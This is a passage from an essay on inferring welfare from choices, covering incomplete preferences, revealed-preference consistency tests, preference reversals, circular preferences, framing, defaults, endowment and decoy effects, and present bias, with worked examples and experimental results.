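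The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how to separate indecision from indifference using choices alone. Suppose Priya, who is undecided, would take either the pass or £40 when those are her only options. If the city adds £42, she will no longer take £40 but might still take the pass. Tom, who is indifferent between the pass and £40, would now take only the £42. Priya's choices violate Samuelson's weak axiom because she was willing to take £40 when the pass was available, but now she might take the pass and would not take £40. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that Eliaz and Ok replaced that axiom with a weaker one, which requires only that the chosen option not be inferior to another on offer.

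This test requires an analyst to know everything Priya would have been willing to take, but a record of purchases contains only what she took. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a method for getting the missing information, in which people select as many items from a menu as they want and lose money if their final choice is an item they left out.

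Checking whether people have a preference is harder without an experiment. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports that testing whether existing records fit an incomplete ranking is computationally hard. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that the totals of people's choices can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences, and apply their method to the 2018 elections in Ohio. But these totals do not identify which people have incomplete preferences.

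### Whether the choice settles the matter

If "preferred" just means "chose", the fact that Priya preferred the pass is not evidence about her welfare. But choosing can create a preference. Once she has the pass, Priya plans her visits around it, and a month later she would refuse to swap it for £40. An analyst can use that preference in later decisions, but it does not show that the pass was better for her than the cash when she filled in the form. If she had taken the cash and paid off the debt, she might have come to prefer that just as firmly.

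If she understood the options and chose in line with her own judgement, her choice still shows that she did not prefer the £40 to the pass. But the analyst cannot infer from it that she would be worse off with the £40, or that the pass is worth at least £40 to her. He would have learned much more if she had turned down £400.

### Whether incomplete preferences invite losing trades

Some philosophers argue that a rational person would have no such gaps, because a trader could exploit them. Suppose Priya holds £42. A trader offers her the pass for the £42, and she agrees because she has no preference between the two. He then offers her £40 for the pass, and she agrees again. She has lost £2 without giving up anything she preferred to what she got in return.

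A similar argument, the money pump, is better known as an objection to preferences that run in a circle. It is stronger there, because someone with circular preferences prefers each trade to refusing it. Priya has no preference for either trade and can turn both down. She can also accept the first and then refuse anything worse than what she has already given up. The objection to this rule is that it makes her refuse £40 just because she once had £42, when only her current options should matter. That seems a minor drawback in a rule that prevents a sure loss, and it is hardly irrational to remember the first trade when the second would complete a bad bargain.

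Even if the argument succeeded, it would show that Priya has reason to complete her preferences, not that she has. One of her defences, refusing every swap between options she cannot rank, may also mislead an observer. She will keep the pass if she starts with the pass, and the £40 if she starts with the £40. An analyst who treats each refusal as a preference will conclude that she prefers the pass to the cash and the cash to the pass.

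## Testing whether choices are coherent

Priya looks incoherent only if an observer mistakes her refusals for preferences. Some other people do have a preference each time they choose, but their preferences can't all fit into a single ranking. An analyst with enough choices from one person can test for this without knowing that person's tastes.

### The generalised axiom

Samuelson's weak axiom compares two choices at a time, so it misses contradictions that appear only across three or more. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded B, B when she could have afforded C, and C when she could have afforded A, and the third basket was too expensive each time. No two of these choices conflict, but together they imply that she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

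The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out circles of any length. To apply it, the analyst takes a list of purchases and prices and works through it in this order:

- He calculates what each basket would have cost at the prices of every other purchase. If she could have afforded B when she bought A, he infers that she likes A at least as much as B.
- He links these comparisons into chains. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, he infers that she likes A at least as much as C.
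- He looks for contradictions. If a chain leads from A down to C, she must never have bought C when A would have cost less.

If A would have cost the same as C, she might like them equally. If A would have cost less, she could have bought it and spent the change on something extra, so buying C implies that she strictly prefers it, assuming she would always rather have more.

By Afriat's theorem, purchases that satisfy the axiom are consistent with some utility function. The axiom does not restrict what the person wants, so she can rank cake above medicine and still satisfy it.

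Passing the test means little if a shopper's budget lines rarely cross. If her income rises every year while prices stay the same, she could never have afforded this year's basket last year. She will pass the test no matter what she buys, so the analyst learns nothing about whether she is consistent.

### Measuring a violation

Someone who makes one small slip fails GARP, just as someone who chooses at random does, so economists also measure how large the violations are. Suppose coffee costs £1 a cup and cake £2 a slice, and a shopper buys 2 cups and 4 slices. The next week coffee costs £2 and cake £1, and she buys 4 cups and 2 slices.

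| | 2 cups, 4 slices | 4 cups, 2 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: coffee £1, cake £2 | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| Week 2: coffee £2, cake £1 | £8 | £10 (bought) |

A shopper buys a different basket of goods in each of two weeks, though each time the other basket would have cost £2 less. Each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought that week to the other, so no single ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

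Afriat's efficiency index measures how far an analyst must shrink a shopper's budgets before her choices stop contradicting each other. If he multiplies both of her £10 weekly budgets by 0.9, she has £9 each week and could still afford the other basket at £8, so the contradiction remains. If he multiplies them by 0.8, she has exactly £8, so the other basket is no longer cheaper than her budget and she might like the two equally. The index is the largest multiplier that removes every contradiction, so it is 0.8 here and 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

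The usual interpretation, which assumes that her tastes stayed the same, is that she wasted up to a fifth of her money. She paid £10 for a basket in the first week, but her later choice suggests she would have been happier with one that cost £8. If she had guests in the first week who liked cake, though, she may have wasted nothing.

### Consistency among Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, calculated the index for 1,182 adults in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. A computer then picked one account, with each equally likely, and only the points in that account counted. The rate of exchange between the accounts varied from round to round. In one round, she might choose 50 blue points, 100 red points or any mix on the line between them. The researchers paid her for one randomly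 chosen round, at 25 cents a point.

Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.881, which means they had to shrink a typical person's budgets by about 12 per cent to remove her contradictions. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659. On average, about 22 of a person's 25 choices fitted a single ranking. Most people were therefore much more consistent than chance, but only 23 per cent never violated the axiom. Forty-five per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested.

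Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. In their main analysis of 517 households, Choi and colleagues found that, among households with similar incomes and education, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 18 per cent more wealth. The result changed little when they also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. They think the score reflects a general ability to make decisions.

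This is some of the best evidence that inconsistency in an experiment is related to anything outside it. But the link was weaker when the researchers used Varian's own measure of consistency, and a correlation cannot show that inconsistent choices made anyone poorer. Wealth is also not the same as welfare, since a couple who spent their savings on travel may be no worse off than neighbours who kept theirs.

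### Consistent choices can still be bad ones

Someone who put all her points in the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, because her choices fit a ranking in which only blue points matter. But in a round that offers 50 blue points or 100 red ones, she chooses an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything in the same account.

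To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a copy of their choices with the two accounts swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so someone who cared only about her winnings should have been willing to make the swapped choices too. With the copies included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The researchers call consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for good decisions.

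They could make this check because they knew the odds and could assume that everybody wanted more money. An analyst with shopping records has no such standard to judge choices against. A man who spends a tenth of his income every month on a useless tonic can pass GARP, and so can a mother who always puts her child's interests before her own. The students' prices were orderly too, even though they depended on social security numbers. People can also pass by following a simple rule without working out what they want. Passing the test lets the analyst assign someone a ranking, but it doesn't show that she ranks options by how good they are for her.

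### Preference reversal

People also contradict themselves when they choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one such pair, the safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average.

Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet, but says it is worth exactly $4 to her and the riskier bet exactly $6. Her answers form a circle:

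safer bet ≻ riskier bet ∼ $6 ≻ $4 ∼ safer bet

In the first experiment of Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for its other features. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the prize influences their prices more than their choices. The two psychologists added that "one need not call this behavior irrational". Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports a repeat of the experiment with gamblers in Las Vegas.

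The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work as applied to economics, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They tried to exclude the explanations an economist would think of first:

- Carelessness: some participants made their decisions for real money.
- Indifference: people could say that they didn't care which bet they got, and few did.
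- Bargaining: sellers often ask for more than they would accept, so some participants instead named the sum that was exactly as good as the bet, and reversals persisted.
- Growing richer during the session: participants knew that only one decision, picked at random, would count.

When people chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent with them. The increase doesn't show that money made people less consistent, because the number of these reversals hardly changed, at 71 among 44 people without stakes and 69 among 46 people with them. The percentage rose because people chose the safer bet less often when the stakes were real.

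Collins and James (2015) recount that preference reversals persisted through all of Grether and Plott's variations, but that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. Collins and James attribute the reversals to a combination of random error and the way people have to answer.

In *On choice inconsistency*, Oliver (2024) argues that random error would produce reversals in both directions about equally often. In Grether and Plott's experiment with real stakes, 69 reversals went in the usual direction and only 22 in the other. Oliver infers that people mean to choose as they do.

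That inference is too quick, because people who make more mistakes when pricing bets than when choosing between them will produce more reversals in one direction than the other by chance. If 100 people all prefer the safer bet, mistakes in 10 per cent of choices and 30 per cent of prices would give about 27 reversals in the usual direction and 7 in the other. This example does not fit Grether and Plott's participants, most of whom chose the riskier bet when the stakes were real. But even if the pattern is systematic, it need not be intentional. If people price a bet by starting with the prize and unwittingly adjusting too little, their prices will all be off in the same direction.

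### Circles and changing preferences

The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for circles in choices alone, and in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) he claimed to show that they occur in predictable conditions. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Each step along the series cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, which participants saw only as a slightly larger shaded area on a disc. Tversky expected people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the two ends of the series and take the better chance.

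Tversky tested eight students, picked from 18 because they seemed likely to choose this way. Each student chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times. Since students did not always give the same answer, he counted a student as preferring whichever gamble she chose more than half the time. By that standard, most of the eight had circular preferences.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows what is wrong with the standard through the example of a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so her ranking of the places changes with the day. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the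 alumni centre 20 times. Her preferences therefore seem to go in a circle, even though her ranking on each day is coherent.

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for such changes. If a person has some ranking every time she chooses, then for any three options A, B and C:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

P(A over B) is the share of occasions on which she picks A over B. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose someone else picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time. She fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1. She ranks A below B and B below C at most 10 per cent of the time each, so she should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

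When they applied this test to many sets of choices, including some from experiments designed to produce circular choices, violations were about as rare as expected by chance. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, adds that several recent attempts to replicate Tversky's result failed to find his pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambling task and found that many people violated his standard in predictable ways, as the adviser also does.

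However, some people with circular preferences would also pass the newer test. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, chooses each option in a pair half the time and passes easily. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the test, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice, with another way of analysing the data. Recording which answers a person gives in the same sitting would help. If she shows the same circular pattern in sitting after sitting, changing tastes and random slips become poor explanations.

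Tversky's experiment is weak evidence that many people have circular preferences. An analyst who finds a circular pattern in someone's purchases should first check whether the buyer's circumstances changed between purchases.

### What a circle does to the verdict

Suppose Maria's preferences really are circular, so that she prefers the bus pass to cinema vouchers, the vouchers to swimming tickets, and the swimming tickets to the pass. Whichever she has, she would prefer one of the others, so none of them is her preferred option. An engineer who wants a single score for each of a chatbot's answers has the same difficulty if people's ratings are circular.

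The city could give her the pass this year, swimming tickets next year, vouchers the year after and then the pass again. If she is better off whenever she gets what she prefers, each change is an improvement, yet after three changes she is back where she started. The analyst can still use her preferences about options outside the circle. If she prefers all three benefits to £5 in cash, the circle is no reason to doubt that each of them is better for her than £5.

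A trader can use this circle of preferences to take Maria's money, in what is called a money pump. Maria has the pass, and the trader offers her swimming tickets in exchange for the pass and £1. She agrees, then pays £1 to swap the tickets for vouchers and another £1 to swap the vouchers for the pass. She now has the pass she started with and £3 less. Since she would rather have the pass and the £3 than just the pass, she is worse off by her own standards, whichever preference in the circle is mistaken.

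The economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum use this idea to measure inconsistency in purchases. In the coffee and cake example, a trader could buy each basket for £8 in the week it was cheap and sell it to the shopper for £10 in the week she wanted it. He would make £4 in total from the £20 she spent.

Choi and colleagues treat the possibility of such exploitation as a reason to make consistency a test of good decisions. But that possibility shows only that someone can lose money if she acts on circular preferences one trade at a time without looking ahead. Maria may lose nothing if no trader turns up, and she may stop paying once she notices the pattern. The analyst also can't tell from the risk of exploitation which of her preferences to correct. Someone who consistently ranked the worst option for her at the top could not be exploited this way, but her consistency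 would not make her better off.

The argument is even weaker when preferences change. If the adviser paid a small fee each day to move the meeting nearer to her classroom, she would spend money all week and end up where she began, but she would also have had a short walk every day.

### The defence of inconsistent choice

Some economists think analysts should stop treating inconsistency as a fault. Oliver takes up a claim from Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that inconsistency can be a legitimate part of how people choose. He argues that when someone chooses A over B in one context and B over A in another, an official cannot tell which choice is the mistake, and that often neither is, because the context changes what the options are worth to that person. Oliver calls assuming otherwise the "error error". He makes an exception for people who clearly misunderstood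 what was on offer, and he wants regulators to be able to stop some sellers from manipulating choices.

One of Oliver's examples is the Allais paradox. Many people would take £1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. This combination violates the standard theory of choice under risk, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million taken away from each. Oliver asks what is wrong with giving extra weight to certainty, since it frees people from worry. He notes that people who had chosen this way generally did not want to change their answers after Slovic and Tversky explained the paradox to them.

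He is right about this case, but it is an easy one. The four options are all different, so a single ranking can be consistent with both choices. The choices violate a theory about how people should weigh risks, but an analyst can drop that theory and still infer a ranking from them.

Preference reversals are harder to defend, because people's choices and prices concern the same two bets. Oliver reports that when Lichtenstein explained to people what they had done, most stood by both their choices and their prices. This is good evidence that the answers were not slips, but much weaker evidence that both accurately reflect what the bets are worth to them, since people may also stand by an answer to avoid admitting a mistake.

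Even if Oliver is also right about reversals, the analyst still cannot infer a person's welfare from her choices alone. If both her answers are legitimate, each is at most a guide to her welfare in the context where she gave it, and the analyst needs a reason to use one rather than the other. The adviser's timetable explains why her preferences change, so the analyst can work out which meeting place suits her on a Wednesday. With the two bets, only the question changes, and the analyst would have to explain why asking someone for a price should make the riskier bet better for her.

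## Testing whether choices depend on framing and context

Asking people for a price instead of a choice can change their answers even though what they would get stays the same, and so can other changes in presentation. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in how the same options are described or presented. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, use the term "decision frame" for a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities in a decision. They compare frames to places from which someone might view two mountains. Moving from one place to another may change which mountain looks taller, even though the mountains' heights stay the same.

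To test for such effects, the city in the bus pass example could vary four things:

- The description: the form could offer "a year of free travel" or "travel worth giving up £40 for".
- The default: residents who don't reply could receive the pass, or they could receive the cash.
- The reference point: the city could post everyone a pass and then offer to buy it back for £40, so that residents think of the cash as replacing something they own.
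- The menu: the city could add a free pass that works only on weekdays, which nobody has reason to take while the full pass is also free.

Adding an option that nobody wants shouldn't affect how people choose between the existing ones.

### Different words for the same outcome

Tversky and Kahneman told 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose A. Another 155 students read about the same disease but chose between Programme C, under which 400 people would die, and Programme D, under which there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although it seems to be the same programme as A.

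Each student saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have switched between versions, taking the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that people weigh lives saved or lost by the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2, so the certain option looks better. If the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a badness of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a badness of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

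The victims were imaginary strangers, so the answers are weak evidence about the students' own welfare. But Tversky and Kahneman found a similar shift when one participant in ten played for real money. They described a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who got past that stage would get either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, and had to choose between these before the game began. Of 85 people, 74 per cent picked the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, which are the same two gambles with the probabilities of the two stages multiplied together. Only 42 per cent picked the $30. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignored the first stage because it was the same whatever they chose, and so treated the $30 as guaranteed.

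### Defaults

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied automatic enrolment in a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan. Employees hired earlier had to sign up, while those hired later were enrolled unless they opted out. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment.

A dislike of paperwork could explain that result, but it less easily explains Madrian and Shea's other finding. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. An analyst who looked only at the later employees would conclude that the combination was popular.

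Madrian and Shea attribute employees' tendency to stay in the default fund partly to inertia and partly to their taking the default as investment advice. An employee who never got round to filling in the form has not judged the fund at all, whereas one who took the default as advice has made a judgement. Whether that judgement is a good guide to her welfare depends on why the employer picked the fund.

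### Owning the mug

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. The campus bookstore sold the mugs for $6. For each price on a list, students with a mug marked whether they would sell it, and students without one marked whether they would buy one. Since ownership depended only on where people sat, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds, the students agreed to trade 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for this tendency to value something more once one owns it.

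The researchers had anticipated that students might be confused or bargain out of habit, so they first had the same students trade tokens that could be cashed in for set amounts. The students made 33 token trades over three rounds, the number theory predicted.

Another objection, raised by Franciosi and co-authors (1996), is that sellers in a later version of the experiment were slightly richer than buyers, because sellers received a free mug while buyers had to spend their own cash. A different experiment by Kahneman and colleagues avoids this problem. They divided 77 students into sellers, buyers and "choosers", who decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers both went home with either a mug or the cash, and neither group paid anything. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the median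 buyer's $2.87.

The effect can also reverse choices between two goods. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment by Knetsch in which 56 per cent of students offered a mug or a chocolate bar took the mug. Among students who already had the mug and could swap it for the chocolate, 89 per cent kept it. Among those who already had the chocolate, only 10 per cent swapped it for the mug.

### Adding an option that nobody wants

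In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among products such as beers. One six-pack cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, a third six-pack that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. It was clearly worse than the other $1.80 beer, but not clearly worse than the $2.60 beer, which cost more.

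Most theories of choice imply a condition called regularity. If menu B contains everything on menu A and something more, then for any option x on menu A:

P(x chosen from A) ≥ P(x chosen from B)

Adding a decoy to a menu made people more likely to choose one of the existing options, which breaks the rule that a new option can only take buyers away from the others. For example, 44 per cent of students picked a particular car from a menu of two, but 66 per cent picked it when the menu also included a decoy that was worse than that car. Across six kinds of product, the average gain was 9.2 percentage points. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only about 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers.

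Later researchers have disputed how far this result extends beyond such tables of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or recognise at least some of what distinguished the options, and found no decoy effect in any. Sometimes the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the option it was meant to favour. After tasting cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53 per cent of people chose grape, but only 39 per cent did when they had also tasted a watered-down grape. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, 11 of which reliably succeeded.

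Frederick and colleagues think it matters whether chances are given as numbers. They offered 507 people a 73 per cent chance of $197 or a 28 per cent chance of $516. When they added a decoy, a 23 per cent chance of $507, the share choosing the $516 gamble rose from 14 to 28 per cent. When they showed the chances as shaded areas on a wheel instead, adding the decoy raised the share only from 24 to 26 per cent.

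Presenting options as numbers can't fully explain decoy effects, because later experiments have also found them with pictures, and their strength has varied with the order of the options on the page. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) observe in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that there is less evidence from shops than from laboratories. An analyst has more reason to suspect a decoy effect in a table of prices and star ratings than at a market stall, but shouldn't assume a gain of 9 points in either.

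### What follows when a choice changes with the frame

Suppose Maria takes the pass when the form describes it one way and the £40 when it describes it another way. The argument against inferring her welfare from both choices goes as follows:

1. The pass leads to the same outcome for her under either description, and so does the cash.
2. She chooses the pass under one description and the cash under the other.
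3. If both choices ranked the outcomes by how good they are for her, the pass would be better for her than the cash and the cash better for her than the pass.
4. That is impossible.
5. So at least one of her choices does not rank the outcomes by her welfare.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show which choice to discard. Perhaps the analyst can learn nothing from either, because Maria has no preference and simply chose according to the wording. The first check, on whether she has a preference at all, therefore matters here too. Kahneman and colleagues thought that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices requires some uncertainty about how to compare a mug with money. There is no such uncertainty with a $5 note, so nobody wants more than $5 for one.

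When frames disagree only over a certain range, an analyst can still use the choices people make outside it. A student might value the mug at $7.12 as a seller and at $3.12 as a chooser. In either role she would rather have the mug than $2, and would rather have $8 than the mug. Her choice depends on her role only for amounts between her two valuations, so this framing effect gives no reason to doubt her choices outside that range.

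### When the outcomes are not really the same

Most disputes about particular framing effects concern the first premise. It is open to question even in the disease problem, because the description of Programme A does not mention the other 400 people. A student who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has reason to think A better than C, under which 400 die. The two-stage gamble is a cleaner case because the prizes and their chances are fully specified.

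Sen's case of the last apple shows that changing the menu can also change what someone chooses. If Erna takes the apple, she leaves other people with nothing, unless there is also an orange. How she ranks taking the apple therefore depends on what else is available, and economists call such choices menu-dependent. Huber and colleagues mention two more examples, from Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. A woman in a small town no longer wants a hat when the shop also has a duplicate, because someone else might wear the other one. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish becomes willing to order that dish when the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

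The hat case is easy because another woman wearing the same hat is a real difference in the outcome. The dish case is harder. If a friend is paying, ordering the most expensive dish may look greedy, so the diner has a reason to care what else is on the menu. If she is eating alone and paying for herself, the new dish changes neither her meal nor her bill.

Menus, defaults and descriptions can also carry information. An employee may reasonably assume that her employer put some thought into the default fund. Huber and colleagues suggest that students who saw a decoy may at first have thought it was a popular product. In such cases the outcomes are the same, but the chooser's beliefs about them differ, much as when Sam mistook wasabi for avocado cream. If the information is true, the frame is relevant to what she should choose. If the employer picked the fund because it was easy to administer,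 she has drawn the wrong conclusion from the default.

The mugs are the most difficult case. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that sellers and choosers have truly different preferences, because giving something up feels like a loss. If so, a seller who takes $5 feels a pang of regret that a chooser doesn't. That could justify the seller's higher price, but only if avoiding the regret is worth about $4. It is hard to believe that losing a mug one has owned for a few minutes is that painful. Perhaps sellers expect more regret than they would feel, in which case the higher price overstates what keeping the mug is worth to them.

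### Telling a relevant difference from an irrelevant one

An analyst might hope to settle these questions by collecting more choices. Comparing Erna with a shopper who switches beers because of a decoy shows why that is not enough:

| | Erna | Beer shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Chooses nothing over the apple | Chooses the $2.60 beer over the better $1.80 beer |
| Third option added | Orange: now takes the apple | Worse $1.80 beer: now takes the better $1.80 beer |

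In both records, the person switches when a third option appears but doesn't choose that option. Erna's switch is sensible because of a fact about manners, which neither record includes. Redescribing the options, as with "the last apple", would make the shopper consistent too. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way of judging welfare from choices across frames, and their method also requires the analyst to decide which features of a situation count as frames.

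He therefore needs evidence from outside the choices, such as the person's reasons. Erna can say that she didn't want to take the last piece, and other people will recognise this as a reason. Few shoppers would say that a beer became better value because the shop put a worse one next to it. But people do not always know why they chose something, and they can make up respectable reasons afterwards.

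The analyst can also show people what the frame may have hidden. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In one, 84 per cent chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent chose a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three per cent made both choices. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. This is strong evidence that presenting the decisions separately misled people, and it indicates that the choice between the combined gambles is the one to trust.

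Most framing effects are harder to resolve. A student who sees both versions of the disease problem may realise that her answers conflict, but neither version shows that one programme is better in every respect. Putting the versions side by side also creates a new frame, and she may stick to her first answer just to appear consistent.

An employer could test whether employees treat a default fund as advice by telling some new hires that it picked the fund at random. If they kept the fund less often than new hires who weren't told this, some of the others had probably taken the default as advice. A week after the mug sales, a researcher could ask sellers whether they missed their mugs. Someone would still have to make a value judgement about whether a brief pang of loss counts towards a person's welfare, and how much.

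### Consistency within a single frame

None of these differences would appear in data from a single frame. In the first mug experiment, the median owner's price was $5.25 in all four rounds, and the median buyer's was $2.25 in the last three. An analyst who saw only the owners' prices would find a steady preference for keeping the mug over $5, while the buyers' prices alone would show an equally steady unwillingness to pay $5 for it.

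The coherence tests in the previous section have the same limitation. The Dutch adults saw their task in the same format in every round. Someone could score a perfect 1 in that format and another perfect 1 when the task described losses instead of gains, yet rank the options differently in each. Similarly, an employee who keeps the default fund for thirty years never contradicts herself.

To detect a framing effect, an analyst needs choices from at least two frames, preferably randomly assigned. If an experiment isn't possible, the analyst can look for a date when the presentation changed but the options did not, as Madrian and Shea did with automatic enrolment. The analyst also needs to know which frame each person saw. For instance, if a company trains a chatbot on ratings from several page layouts but keeps only the ratings, it may mistake differences between layouts for differences in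 taste.

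## When people choose against their own judgement

Maria has an early shift on Tuesday, so on Sunday she decides to go to bed at eleven on Monday night. But that night she watches videos on her phone until one. She may have a definite preference for sleep that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the options, but an analyst who sees only her screen time will conclude that she prefers watching videos.

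### Weak will, changed minds and impatience

Whether he is wrong depends on what she thought at midnight. If she still judged that sleep was better and kept watching anyway, she showed what philosophers call weakness of will, which means acting against a judgement you hold at the time. If she decided at midnight that the videos were worth a tired morning, she changed her mind, and her choice reflects her new preference. She broke Sunday's resolution in both cases, so a broken resolution does not prove weakness of will.

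Someone can be impatient without choosing against her own judgement. If she discounts the future at a steady rate, she cares less about each day than about the day before it, always by the same proportion. She might stay up late on Monday, but she would have planned to on Sunday, because she would have weighed Monday night against Tuesday morning in the same way then.

### Present bias

When people abandon a plan at the last moment, economists usually explain it by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. A person with present bias multiplies the value of something today by 1, something tomorrow by βδ, something in two days by βδ², and so on. The factor δ discounts value at a constant rate for each day of delay, while β applies once to everything later than today.

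Suppose Maria has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, so she gives everything after today half weight, however far off it is. Someone offers her £100, or £150 if she waits one more day. The table shows what each sum is worth to her when she chooses.

| | £100 | £150 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| £100 available today | 100 | 75 |
| £100 available in 30 days | 50 | 75 |

A person might choose £100 today over £150 later, but prefer the £150 when both payments are pushed back by a month. On day 30, when she could have the £100 immediately, she would switch to it if she were allowed to.

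Steady discounting can't produce this reversal. Someone with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.5 also values £150 tomorrow at £75, so she takes the £100. When both sums are 30 days further away, she halves both values 30 times, so the £100 is still worth more to her.

Even a reversal doesn't prove weak will, because the model describes what Maria would choose at each date, not what she judges to be better. She may also reverse her choice because she doubts that she will be paid. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, lists such distrust among the problems with experiments that offer people money now or later. If Maria thinks that half of all promised payments never arrive, she will value £150 tomorrow at £75 and make the same choices as in the table without any bias. The slides add that people who can borrow and save freely should take whichever sum is worth more at market interest rates,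 so their answers need not reveal how patient they are.

A present-biased person's plans depend on whether she expects the bias. If Maria is what economists call "sophisticated", she knows on Sunday that the videos will tempt her, and may leave her phone in the kitchen. If she is "naive", she expects to keep to her plan and takes no precautions.

### Paying for a gym and not going

Gym memberships let researchers compare what people plan with what they do when their own money is at stake. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier used billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee, an annual fee or $100 for a ten-visit pass. Those who paid more than $70 a month went just over four times a month in their first six months, paying about $17 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would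 have saved money with the pass. Over their whole membership, monthly members spent an average of $1,423, which was $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

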